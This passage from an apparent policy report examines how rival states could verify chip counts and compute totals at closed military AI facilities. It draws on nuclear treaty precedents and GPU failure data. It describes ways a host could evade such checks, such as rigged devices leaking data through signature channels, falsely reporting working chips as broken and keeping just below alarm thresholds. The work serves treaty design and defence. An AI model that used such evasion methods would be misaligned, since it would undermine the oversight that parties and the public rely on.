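The United States could also design and make the enclosures for the chips in China's facility, and China could do the same for the American one. Each would then have a strong reason to make its enclosures hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think this could work if the side that designs the enclosures can't reach the chips to exploit a backdoor. A closed facility meets that condition unusually well, because the rival's engineers never enter it. An enclosure also doesn't have to read the workload. The host would mainly have to check its sensors and battery for hidden microphones or transmitters.

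They advise against letting one bloc make the other's guarantee processors, partly because a flaw in the licence mechanism could let the manufacturing bloc restrict the other's chips. Leaving out the licences would remove that danger, but a rigged processor could still be used to spy on the other bloc.

### Supervised production and random samples

Even a perfect design could be compromised during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each main bloc at every production site, with cameras, strict access controls and background checks on staff. Factory machines could be set up not to make any other design without an international representative's permission. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and sealed packaging would protect the devices between sites.

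They would also examine a small random sample of finished devices, such as 1 in 1,000, much more closely. Testers would bombard the devices with unexpected inputs, try to open them to see whether the tamper response worked, and photograph the circuits in fine detail. The chance of catching a fraud is calculated in the same way as for modules sampled at the gate. In a batch of 1,000 altered devices, each has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all of them are left out is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the testers have a 63% chance of examining at least one. The table shows the results for other numbers of devices at the same sampling rate.

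| Altered devices | What they could do | Chance that testers examine at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leak secrets | 0.1% |
| 10 | Leak secrets | 1% |
| 200 | Hide up to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year | 18% |
| 1,000 | Hide up to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year | 63% |
| 3,200 | Hide up to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year | 96% |

Sampling therefore protects the verifier much better than the host. A host that wants to hide a large amount of computing has to alter many devices, but a spy may need to alter only one. Testing 3 in every 1,000 devices instead of 1 would raise the chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 rigged devices to 95%. Testers would have to examine half of all devices produced to have an even chance of finding a single rigged one.

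Aarne and Petrie also propose giving each customer a random selection of devices, which would help protect the host. Suppose a rival rigged 10 devices out of a million, and the example facility received 20,000 at random. The facility would have about an 18% chance of receiving at least one rigged device. With 100 rigged devices, the chance would be 87%, while the testers would have less than a 10% chance of examining one. Random assignment makes espionage less convenient, but a determined rival could overcome it by rigging more devices, so the host would have to depend mainly on blocking the ways data could leave the building.

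If the testers recognised only one in ten of the altered devices they examined, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to about 10%. A recognition rate that low is a real possibility if the changes are hidden in the dopants. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum discussion, considers mixing deliberately altered chips into the sample to see whether the testers find them. It also mentions X-ray and infrared imaging, which might let testers examine a chip without destroying it.

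*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspecting randomly chosen chips for tampering, both at data centres and soon after production. For chips bound for a closed facility, the earlier inspection is easier for a military to accept, because the chips have not yet held any secrets.

### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya thinks researchers should put much less effort into chips two rival states can both trust. He would instead let each state use processors it trusts and cross-check their results, as in the Secure Gateway Device.

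A clear advantage of his approach for a military is that the host has to prove only that nothing leaves except the agreed message, not that the rival's equipment is harmless. The rival's device could still collect secrets, but it would have great difficulty sending them out.

Each state could install its own electricity meter on the same cable, and the two sides could compare readings. The meters would have no access to the data on the chips. Engineers have understood such sensors for more than a century, and both sides could take samples apart. These meters are the easiest for rivals to trust, but they are also the least accurate, because power gives only a rough estimate of operations.

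To count operations precisely, both states' processors would need a copy of the data or instructions going to the chips, so the host would have to let the rival's processor see part of the workload, even if only the sizes of the matrices. Cross-checking also doesn't stop the host from tampering with the rival's processor, which would still need a secure enclosure or guards.

For a closed facility, combining the two approaches seems better than relying on either one alone. The two sides could use open designs for the signing chips, enclosures made by the rival, and separate processors whose totals each side compares. Building one perfect chip that both militaries trust looks like the slowest option and the least likely to succeed.

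### When acceptance is plausible

A military would be much more likely to accept the hardware if its rival had to install it too. Both would then run the same risks, and a state that cut off spare parts or planted a spying device could expect its rival to do the same. Both sides would need similar terms, even if their chips differed. If a Chinese facility had an American meter but no American facility had Chinese equipment, Beijing would see it as a repeat of the H20 dispute.

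The rival's total also has to be worth knowing. Suppose a military believes its rival's closed facilities hold between 5,000 and 100,000 chips. If it plans for the worst case, it may build five times as much as it would if it knew the figure was 20,000. A trustworthy report could save it that expense and slow the race. If its intelligence agencies already know the figure is between 18,000 and 22,000, the report is worth much less, and the military may decide not to let a rival's hardware into the building to get it.

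Finally, the host needs the right to take the hardware apart. It could pick devices at random from each delivery and examine them before installing the rest, just as the verifier examines devices that come out. The more devices the host opens, the more it learns about how to defeat them, so the treaty would have to limit the number. With a limit of 60 from a delivery of 20,000, the host would have a 95% chance of picking at least one rigged device if the rival had rigged 1,000, but only a 0.3% chance if the rival had rigged one.

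This is hard to negotiate while the two governments distrust each other on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access, verification and relative advantage could affect any US-Chinese discussion of AI safety. It notes that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. The two militaries could start with one unclassified computing centre each, where a rigged or faulty meter would do little harm. Their engineers could attack the hardware there for a few years before anyone proposed installing it beside secret work.

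## What have earlier treaties accepted from military sites?

No treaty has metered a military's computing, but nuclear treaties have dealt with similar problems. Under Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards, a state may take uranium out of inspection for non-explosive military use if it keeps reporting the total. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on sensors that states run on their own territory. Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other for years how many nuclear warheads they had deployed, and each let the other check a few of them.

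### Uranium withdrawn for submarines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons and requires them to accept IAEA inspection of their peaceful nuclear work. It does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, some of which run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. According to VCDNP (2021), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, some states had asked for wording that left them free to acquire such submarines. The centre thinks the submarines are excluded from inspection to protect secrets such as the design of the reactor and its fuel, the range between refuellings and the submarines' deployments.

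Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets the terms. "Safeguards" in the table are the agency's inspections, measurements, seals and cameras.

| Paragraph 14 | Nearest equivalent for a closed facility |
|---|---|
| The state tells the IAEA about the activity and makes clear that it breaks no promise to use the material only peacefully | Declare the site, and confirm that no chip in it came with a civilian-use condition |
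| The state makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons while safeguards are off | Promise not to do anything the treaty bans outright |
| Safeguards are off only while the material is in the military activity | Exempt chips only while they are in the closed building |
| Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use | Let inspectors examine any chip that leaves for civilian use |
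| The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the excluded material, and of any exports | Report the number and model of the chips |
| The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting, without approving the activity or gaining classified knowledge of it | Let the verifier negotiate the form of the report but never see the workload |

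The total in the fifth row covers all the excluded material in the state, so the IAEA doesn't have to learn how much is in any one submarine. Like a chip count, it reports stock. The state doesn't have to report how much energy the reactors produced, which would suggest how far and how hard the submarines had been running. An operations total reveals similar information about how a data centre has been used, so a military could fairly say that paragraph 14 is a precedent only for the chip count.

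The paragraph doesn't let the IAEA measure the material while the navy has it, so the agency has to rely on measurements made before the navy takes the material and after the fuel comes back. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the agency can't verify that a state has kept safeguarded material out of weapons, the model agreement lets the Board report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

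### Half a century without a working arrangement

The model agreement dates from the early 1970s. *All at Sea?* (Philippe, 2014) reported that no state without nuclear weapons had tried to use the option, but three such states are now preparing to do so.

Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. It will first receive complete submarines, then complete, welded power units to install in submarines it builds itself. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes talks with Australia about advance notice, reporting and checks on the nuclear material before it enters the arrangement, and about when safeguards would resume. Australia must tell the agency the material's expected quantity and composition by the day it takes responsibility for it. The talks were still going on in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026) from the Australian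 Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. By then, inspectors had visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples.

Australia has a strong reason to finish the talks. The United States and Britain may not transfer any nuclear material until the arrangement is in place, according to an earlier statement by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. An AI treaty could copy this rule by barring chip deliveries to a closed facility until both sides had agreed on how the facility would report.

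Brazil has a separate agreement with the IAEA, Argentina and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency. Its Article 13 replaces the suspension of safeguards with "special procedures", which apply only while nuclear material is used for propulsion or to operate a vehicle or prototype. In Philippe's reading, fuel could escape safeguards only while it was inside an operating reactor, and the plants that make and store it would stay under inspection. The same approach to chips would exempt them while they are computing but leave the loading dock, repair shop and spare-parts store open to inspectors.

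Brazil (2026) told the treaty's review conference that year that it had consulted both agencies regularly since 2022 and that its submarine would use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Brazil, the inspectors and Brazil worked out a way to check the design of a prototype reactor being built on land without exposing sensitive parts, and tested the method on site in September 2024. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now due 13 years late, in 2038, so there is little urgency.

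South Korea formally asked to begin consultations in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The country hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s.

Not everyone regards paragraph 14 as a model. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the three programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its safeguards. China has insisted on an extra item about the Australian programme on the Board's agenda, over the objections of Australia and its partners. It might be just as suspicious of an exclusion for American military data centres. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has accepted the text of paragraph 14, but nobody yet knows how well it works.

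### Measuring fuel without seeing it

Philippe (2014), in *Safeguarding the Military Naval Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, proposes to keep checking the fuel even while the navy has it. He later helped design the sealed declarations for North Korea, and his scheme for submarines has a similar purpose:

1. Inspectors measure the uranium before it enters the fuel plant, when its form is still unclassified.
2. Workers turn it into fuel inside a "black box", a closed area with as few entrances as possible. Inspectors may enter only when production has stopped and no uncovered fuel is left.
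3. Each piece of fuel leaves in a cask that hides its design. Inspectors use neutrons to measure how much uranium-235 (the kind that sustains a chain reaction) the cask contains, and then seal it.
4. Once the navy has loaded the reactor, inspectors seal the hatch above it.
5. When the navy wants to refuel, inspectors check those seals and leave while the crew opens the reactor. They return to seal the casks of spent fuel. A radiation detector on a pole then confirms that the reactor is empty, so they don't need to look inside.

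The host would tell the IAEA how much uranium each reactor core contains. Philippe argues that this figure need not be secret, because the amount of uranium limits how long a reactor can run before refuelling but does not show how the submarine performs in combat. The same argument applies to a chip count.

He also suggests capping the stock at two cores per reactor, one in the submarine and one spare. From published figures, he estimates that a core for Brazil's prototype would hold about 2,700 kg of uranium, so the cap would be 5,400 kg per submarine. A treaty could similarly cap spare chips at a closed facility. If the example facility were allowed to keep spares equal to 5% of its 20,000 chips, having more than 1,000 spares would be a violation even if nobody had switched them on.

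Philippe's scheme works because uranium doesn't vanish. If 2,700 kg goes into the black box and the casks contain 2,690 kg, then the other 10 kg is either still in the room, missing or a measurement error, and inspectors can go in and look once production stops. Inspectors could account for chips at the gate in the same way, but not for the operations those chips perform. Spent fuel contains radioactive products from which inspectors can estimate, even years later, how much energy it released. Chips contain no comparable record of their use. Engineers can sometimes tell a used chip from a new one, because transistors age, but they can't tell how many operations it performed, so nobody can measure a computation afterwards if the meter fails to record it.

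Submarine fuel and chips also differ in when the danger arises. The European Leadership Network's *The non-proliferation considerations of nuclear-powered submarines* places the main risks at times when the fuel is not powering the submarine. Fuel inside a reactor is hard to divert, so inspectors can accept knowing less about it while it is there. A chip in a closed facility, however, could be used to break the treaty while inspectors can't see it.

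### Test-ban stations that the host runs

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on instruments to deal with a gap like this. The treaty has not entered into force, because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so, but most of its monitoring network is already working. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the full network at 337 facilities. These facilities include stations that record ground vibrations, ocean sound and very low sound in the air, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles.

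Each host owns and operates the stations on its territory. Commercial manufacturers make most of the equipment, and neither the host nor its rivals had to invent a special chip for the stations. The treaty's organisation in Vienna sets the technical requirements and certifies each station.

Authentication at a seismic station works roughly as follows:

1. A sensor in a vault or borehole turns ground movement into a voltage, and a digitiser close to it turns the voltage into numbers.
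2. The digitiser groups the numbers into short blocks, often of ten seconds, and adds the time. It also adds warnings, for example that someone has opened the vault or moved the equipment.
3. It signs each block with a secret key held at the station.
4. The station sends the block and the signature to Vienna. The host can keep a copy.
5. Computers in Vienna check the signature with the public key, and the organisation makes the data available to member states.

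The station doesn't encrypt the data, so the host can read everything before it leaves. This addresses a concern from earlier test-ban talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. If an American instrument on Soviet soil had sent encrypted messages, the Soviets could not have known whether they contained earthquake data or intelligence. With older cryptography, the same secret key was used to authenticate a message and to check it, so a host that could check messages could also forge them. Digital signatures solved this problem by using a separate public key for checking.

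The aggregate report would use the same principle with far less data. However, the test-ban network's signature standard, DSA, has the kind of hidden channel that Simmons found in the plan for missile silos. By hiding 160 bits in a signature every ten seconds, a rigged digitiser could leak about 170 kilobytes a day. That leak would be tolerable from a sensor in a remote vault with no secrets nearby, but not from a meter attached to a military's AI chips.

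A host could also feed the digitiser a false voltage, and the signature would still be valid. This is pointless at a seismic station because the shock from a large explosion travels through the Earth to stations in other countries. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017, without a station in North Korea. If the treaty enters into force, members will also be able to request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve the inspection.

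Computing sends no such signal abroad. Satellites may detect the heat from a data centre, but that gives only a rough idea of how busy the chips are. Only the meter inside the building would measure the total closely, so it would need much better protection than a seismometer.

The host can also stop sending data. In August 2019, after an explosion at a naval test site in northern Russia released radiation, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped transmitting. A Russian official said sending the data was voluntary. Authentication would have exposed altered readings, but it could not make Russia send data.

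Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared the verification rules of 33 arms-control agreements and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. That is a reason to send the monthly report to a joint secretariat, which could run the equipment for both sides. They also warn that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. Unlike a seismometer, which can remain useful for decades, a meter built for one generation of chips may not fit the next.

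### Totals that rivals exchanged

Rival militaries came closest to aggregate reporting under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired on February 5, 2026. Each side gave the other its totals twice a year. The last full set, for September 2022, was public.

| Item | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
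| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

These totals are at least as sensitive as the number of chips in a data centre, yet both militaries accepted the exchange. Each received the same kind of information in return, and each already had a good satellite-based estimate of how many missiles the other had.

New START counted warheads by agreed rules that did not always match the real number. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many. The earlier START treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and counted every missile of that type as carrying that many, even if some carried fewer. Treating every AI chip as if it ran at full speed is the same kind of rule. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which corresponds to metering the operations each chip performs.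 This gave a more accurate total, but inspectors had to check individual missiles against the owner's declaration for each.

Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a code of letters and numbers that the owner applied. The two sides exchanged lists of these codes and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications, including when weapons moved between bases or left service. The owner made both the weapons and their labels. Such labels would be a poor basis for counting chips, since a label is far easier to copy than a key locked inside a device. They worked for missiles because missiles are few, large and slow to build, and because inspectors could visit to read the labels.

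Each side could make up to 18 visits a year. Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice of their arrival in the country and named the base only after they landed. At a base with land-based missiles, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one missile to check. The host took off that missile's nose cone and could cover each warhead to hide its design. The inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host claimed that an object wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

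Under New START, ten of the 18 visits could go to bases with deployed weapons. If a state had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. The same odds would apply to sampled chips, but New START's inspectors could enter working nuclear bases, while AI treaty inspectors could not enter the closed military facilities.

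Outside the bases, each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence, and the treaty forbade either side to interfere with the other's. In the agreements that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, all ten clauses against such interference and all seven bans on concealment were in treaties between two parties. The United States and China could add such clauses to an AI treaty without giving up much. They might agree, for example, not to hide a data centre's cooling equipment or bury its power lines to mislead the other side.

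Missiles were also easier to watch as they left the factory. Under an earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that came out. A missile needs a very large truck, but several AI chips could fit in a suitcase. AI chips also have a civilian market, which missiles don't, so a state could buy a few thousand for its hospitals and later divert them to its army. One hidden chip matters much less than one hidden missile, which may carry several warheads, but thousands of chips are much easier to hide than thousands of missiles.

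Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and each side went back to estimating the other's forces from outside. Those estimates stayed useful for a while because a state needs months to load extra warheads onto a large part of its force. By contrast, the example facility could go from 40% to 90% of its maximum speed in an afternoon, and an inspection the next morning would find the same 20,000 chips.

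## What happens when the report fails or looks wrong?

When the inventory at an ordinary nuclear plant doesn't add up, IAEA inspectors can go back in and recount everything. Baker and colleagues note that this is a common response to ambiguous findings, although it is slow and expensive. The treaty rules out such a recount at a closed facility. If 300 of the example facility's 20,000 chips stop responding, or the monthly total halves without explanation, the verifier has to work out the cause from outside the building.

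### How many chips fall silent through ordinary faults?

Meta has published some of the best figures on faults in large clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, the example facility's 20,000 chips, with eight per server, would have about 170 interruptions in a thirty-day month. Faults in the GPUs themselves caused 32% of Meta's interruptions, which would be about 55 a month at the example facility. The rate may be higher in bigger clusters. The researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, 20,000 chips would have about 480 interruptions a month.

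Many of the chips that fail to respond would later return to service. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that the GPU servers in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, were available 99.5% of the time, though one fault took 23 hours to clear. With the same availability, about 100 of the facility's chips would be out of service whenever a challenge arrived.

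It is unclear how many faults are permanent. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies that measured how often restarting on the same hardware fixed a failure. The rate was 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 older GPUs. Eight required new parts, and only one required a new GPU.

Other studies give a wide range of failure rates:

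- *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer over nearly seven years.
- *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes to GPUs 58.7% of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 54-day run on 16,000 chips.
- Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records ten failures with GPU error codes in 55 days on 504 newer GPUs.
- *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing the vendor to make repairs.

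The table scales these rates to 20,000 chips. Most of the rows include some faults that a reset would clear.

| Source | What it counts | Chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| *DumpsterCluster* | GPUs replaced | 13 |
| *SSH-Net* | First failures of GPUs | About 50 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from GPU faults | About 55 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions from GPU faults | About 170 |
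| Lablup | GPU error codes | About 220 |
| *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures at IBM | 400–1,000 |

If the verifier accepted 55 breakage reports a month without checking them, the host could falsely report up to 660 working chips as broken in a year. Moved to another building, those chips could perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, as much as the facility reports in a month. They would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on a single training run in less than 18 days.

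If the verifier accepted 1,000 failures a month, the host could report 12,000 chips as failed in a year. Some of those chips would really have failed, so the host could hide only the rest. The right rate changes over time. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% as engineers dealt with recurring faults. In the example facility, that would mean going from 400 failures a day to 20, so a rate agreed in the first few months could later let the host hide many working chips.

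The verifier could set off an alarm when, say, more than 70 chips fail in a month. If failures were independent and averaged 55 a month, chance alone would set off the alarm about once every four years at one facility, or two or three times a year in a state with ten. Real faults also come in clusters, which would make false alarms more common. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. A careful cheat could also avoid the alarm by staying just below 70.

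### Returned chips and sealed spares

The safer rule is to keep each broken chip in the count until the host hands it over. Under Scher and colleagues' stricter draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, and the owner may not salvage its parts without permission. If the facility handed over its broken chips every week, only about 13 would be waiting at any time, and roughly 100 more would be temporarily out of service.

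A dead chip can't sign a challenge to prove its identity, so the host might hand over scrap and keep the working chip. A separate guarantee processor might survive the fault and sign for the module. If it doesn't, inspectors would have to compare the casing with its factory measurements.

The host will also want spares. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures. At 5%, the example facility would have 1,000 spares. The two sides could keep them under seal in a store at the gate to stop the host from using them secretly. IAEA inspectors use similar seals to detect undeclared movement of nuclear material, a method described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

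Inspectors would release one spare for each broken chip they received, so the number of chips inside would never rise. At 55 failures a month, 1,000 spares would last about 18 months. The facility would lose nearly two chips a day, but Scher and colleagues' draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for each transfer, so the exchanges would need standing permission.

### Fault or fraud?

A failed check looks the same whether the host cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The risk of detection will not deter a host that can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every anomaly as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the treaty. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical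 evidence.

As an invented example, suppose the verifier initially puts the chance that the host is cheating at 5%. It expects a cheating host to set off the alarm in half of all months and an honest one in 2% of them. A single alarm would then raise the chance of cheating to about 57%, which is hardly enough for an accusation. A second alarm would raise it to 97% if the two were independent. They might not be, since one bad batch of chips could cause alarms for several months in a row.

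Even owners with full access can find faults hard to trace. Salpekar and colleagues describe 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including some in which a machine silently produced wrong results. Meta's engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

A meter may also share the faults of the chip it monitors. Cui and colleagues found that the most fault-prone part of Delta's GPU hardware was a small processor that manages the chip. More than 99% of its errors put the GPU into an error state. A meter that ran as firmware on this processor would probably fail with it, and an honest host would then have to explain a missing reading.

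Cankaya recommends testing the system before deployment to learn what its usual false alarms look like. He also recommends that the two sides agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that ends with a clear finding of error or malice. He does not specify what those investigations would involve.

Baker and colleagues suggest beginning with a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The verifier could then examine the suspect area more closely, use more intrusive methods or demand a precautionary pause. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a host can't build up a serious violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

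Clarification has worked between rivals before. In 1973, the United States noticed new Soviet silos that might have broken a limit on missile launchers. The Soviet Union replied that they were launch-control centres, and further intelligence eventually persuaded the Americans.

### Responses short of open inspection

No published procedure appears to cover an anomaly at a closed AI facility, but the two sides could agree on a sequence like this one:

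| Response | What it could settle | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the challenge | Whether the silent chips had temporary faults | How quickly the host makes repairs |
| Replace the suspect module | Whether one part caused the anomaly, and whether anyone opened it | Any data left in its memory |
| Read a second meter | Whether the first meter failed | Nothing new, if it releases only a total |
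| Measure the outside power supply | Whether the site is shut down, or the total is badly wrong | Energy use, and surges if readings are frequent |
| Visit with equipment shrouded | The chip count and the state of the seals that day | The building's layout, cooling and security |
| Suspend the exclusion | Current use of the chips, if the host complies | The site's secrets, unless the host turns the chips off |

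Repeating the challenge takes almost no effort and could resolve most cases. If each chip is out of service 0.5% of the time, and the second challenge comes after the first set of faults has cleared, a chip has a 1 in 40,000 chance of missing both. On average, fewer than one of the 20,000 chips would miss both because of temporary faults. The host could bring missing chips back between challenges, but a meter sealed to each chip would have kept counting while the chip was away.

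If some chips don't report, the host can send the modules containing them to the gate. If the total looks wrong, the host can replace the device that adds up the figures. If the anomaly continues with a new device, a fault in the old one is no longer a good explanation.

The second meter has to be installed from the start, because adding one after a dispute began would require the access that the host refuses. If the two meters agree, a fault in only one of them is unlikely, but the host may have fed both the same false input.

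An electricity meter outside the fence would not require access to the building. Harack and colleagues list power infrastructure among the things states can assess without each other's cooperation, so the rival probably already knows something about the site's supply. The meter is too imprecise to show that 5% of the chips are missing, but it could help confirm a shutdown. At 80 watts each, 20,000 idle chips would draw 1.6 megawatts, so a reading near zero would mean the chips were off or running on the host's own generators.

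The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a useful precedent for a visit. It lets the host point out sensitive equipment and suggest ways to protect it, and requires inspectors to be as unintrusive as they can while still doing their job. The host of a closed facility could stop all work, clear the memory and cover everything except the sealed casings. At one minute per casing, ten inspectors would need about 33 hours to check all 20,000. They could count the chips but not reconstruct the previous month's operations, and the military would lose the use of the facility for at least a day and a half.

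If the exclusion were suspended, the host would have to admit inspectors fully or turn off the chips until the dispute was over. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly propose complete shutdown as a last resort for monitored sites. When other checks can't provide assurance, operators power down the hardware and the verifier continuously confirms that it stays off. A military might leave the treaty instead, so the threat of suspension is most credible when the host values the treaty more than a few weeks of computing.

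### Silence in a crisis

A host might also stop reporting on purpose, most likely in a crisis, when its rival most wants the figures. The closest precedent is the Russian radiation monitoring stations that stopped transmitting after an explosion in August 2019. Russia first blamed a communications error, then said that sharing the data was voluntary, according to *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019).

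The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the two stations nearest the explosion went offline just before any particles were likely to reach them. Two stations outside the cloud's path kept working, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) describes a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently fail within days of each other. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis said that "making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification".

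The same reasoning could apply to the example facility. If it had three adding devices and each failed independently in 1% of months, all three would fail in the same month only once in a million months. A power cut could stop all three at once, but the electricity meter outside would show it. If all three stop reporting while the building is still drawing its usual 16 megawatts, somebody has probably switched off the reporting.

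If a host stops reporting, inspectors can treat the silence as a warning. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. A host that expected this response would stop reporting only if it had something important to hide.

However, it may be hiding something unrelated to the treaty. The Russian accident apparently involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile, not the kind of nuclear test the stations exist to detect. Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or protect the engine's design. A military on the brink of war would have similar reasons to stop reporting, since its chips might be a target and a sudden rise in the total could reveal its preparations.

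The rival might see the silence as the start of a breakout, which Scher and colleagues define as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Their draft treaty allows other states to disable the chips of a persistent violator, so a frightened rival might consider attacking the facility. If the host expected an attack, it might scatter its chips among other buildings, which would look even more like a breakout.

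Silence is stronger evidence of cheating when honest hosts rarely go silent. Suppose a cheating host would stop reporting in 90% of crises. If an honest host would do so in only 5%, silence multiplies the odds of cheating by 18. If an honest host would do so in half of them, silence multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the verifier would be reckless to treat it as proof.

A treaty could make gaps in reporting less dangerous by allowing the host to announce a pause, during which the verifier would assume that every chip was running at full speed. Under a yearly cap of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the example facility could pause its reports for at most four months if it performed its usual 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each of the other eight.

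The meters would keep counting during the pause, and afterwards the host could release the total for the year so far and recover its unused allowance. This would give the host a reason to resume reporting and the verifier a reason to wait. But the pause would not reassure a rival that feared an immediate breakout. A crisis as long as the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, could begin and end between two monthly reports.
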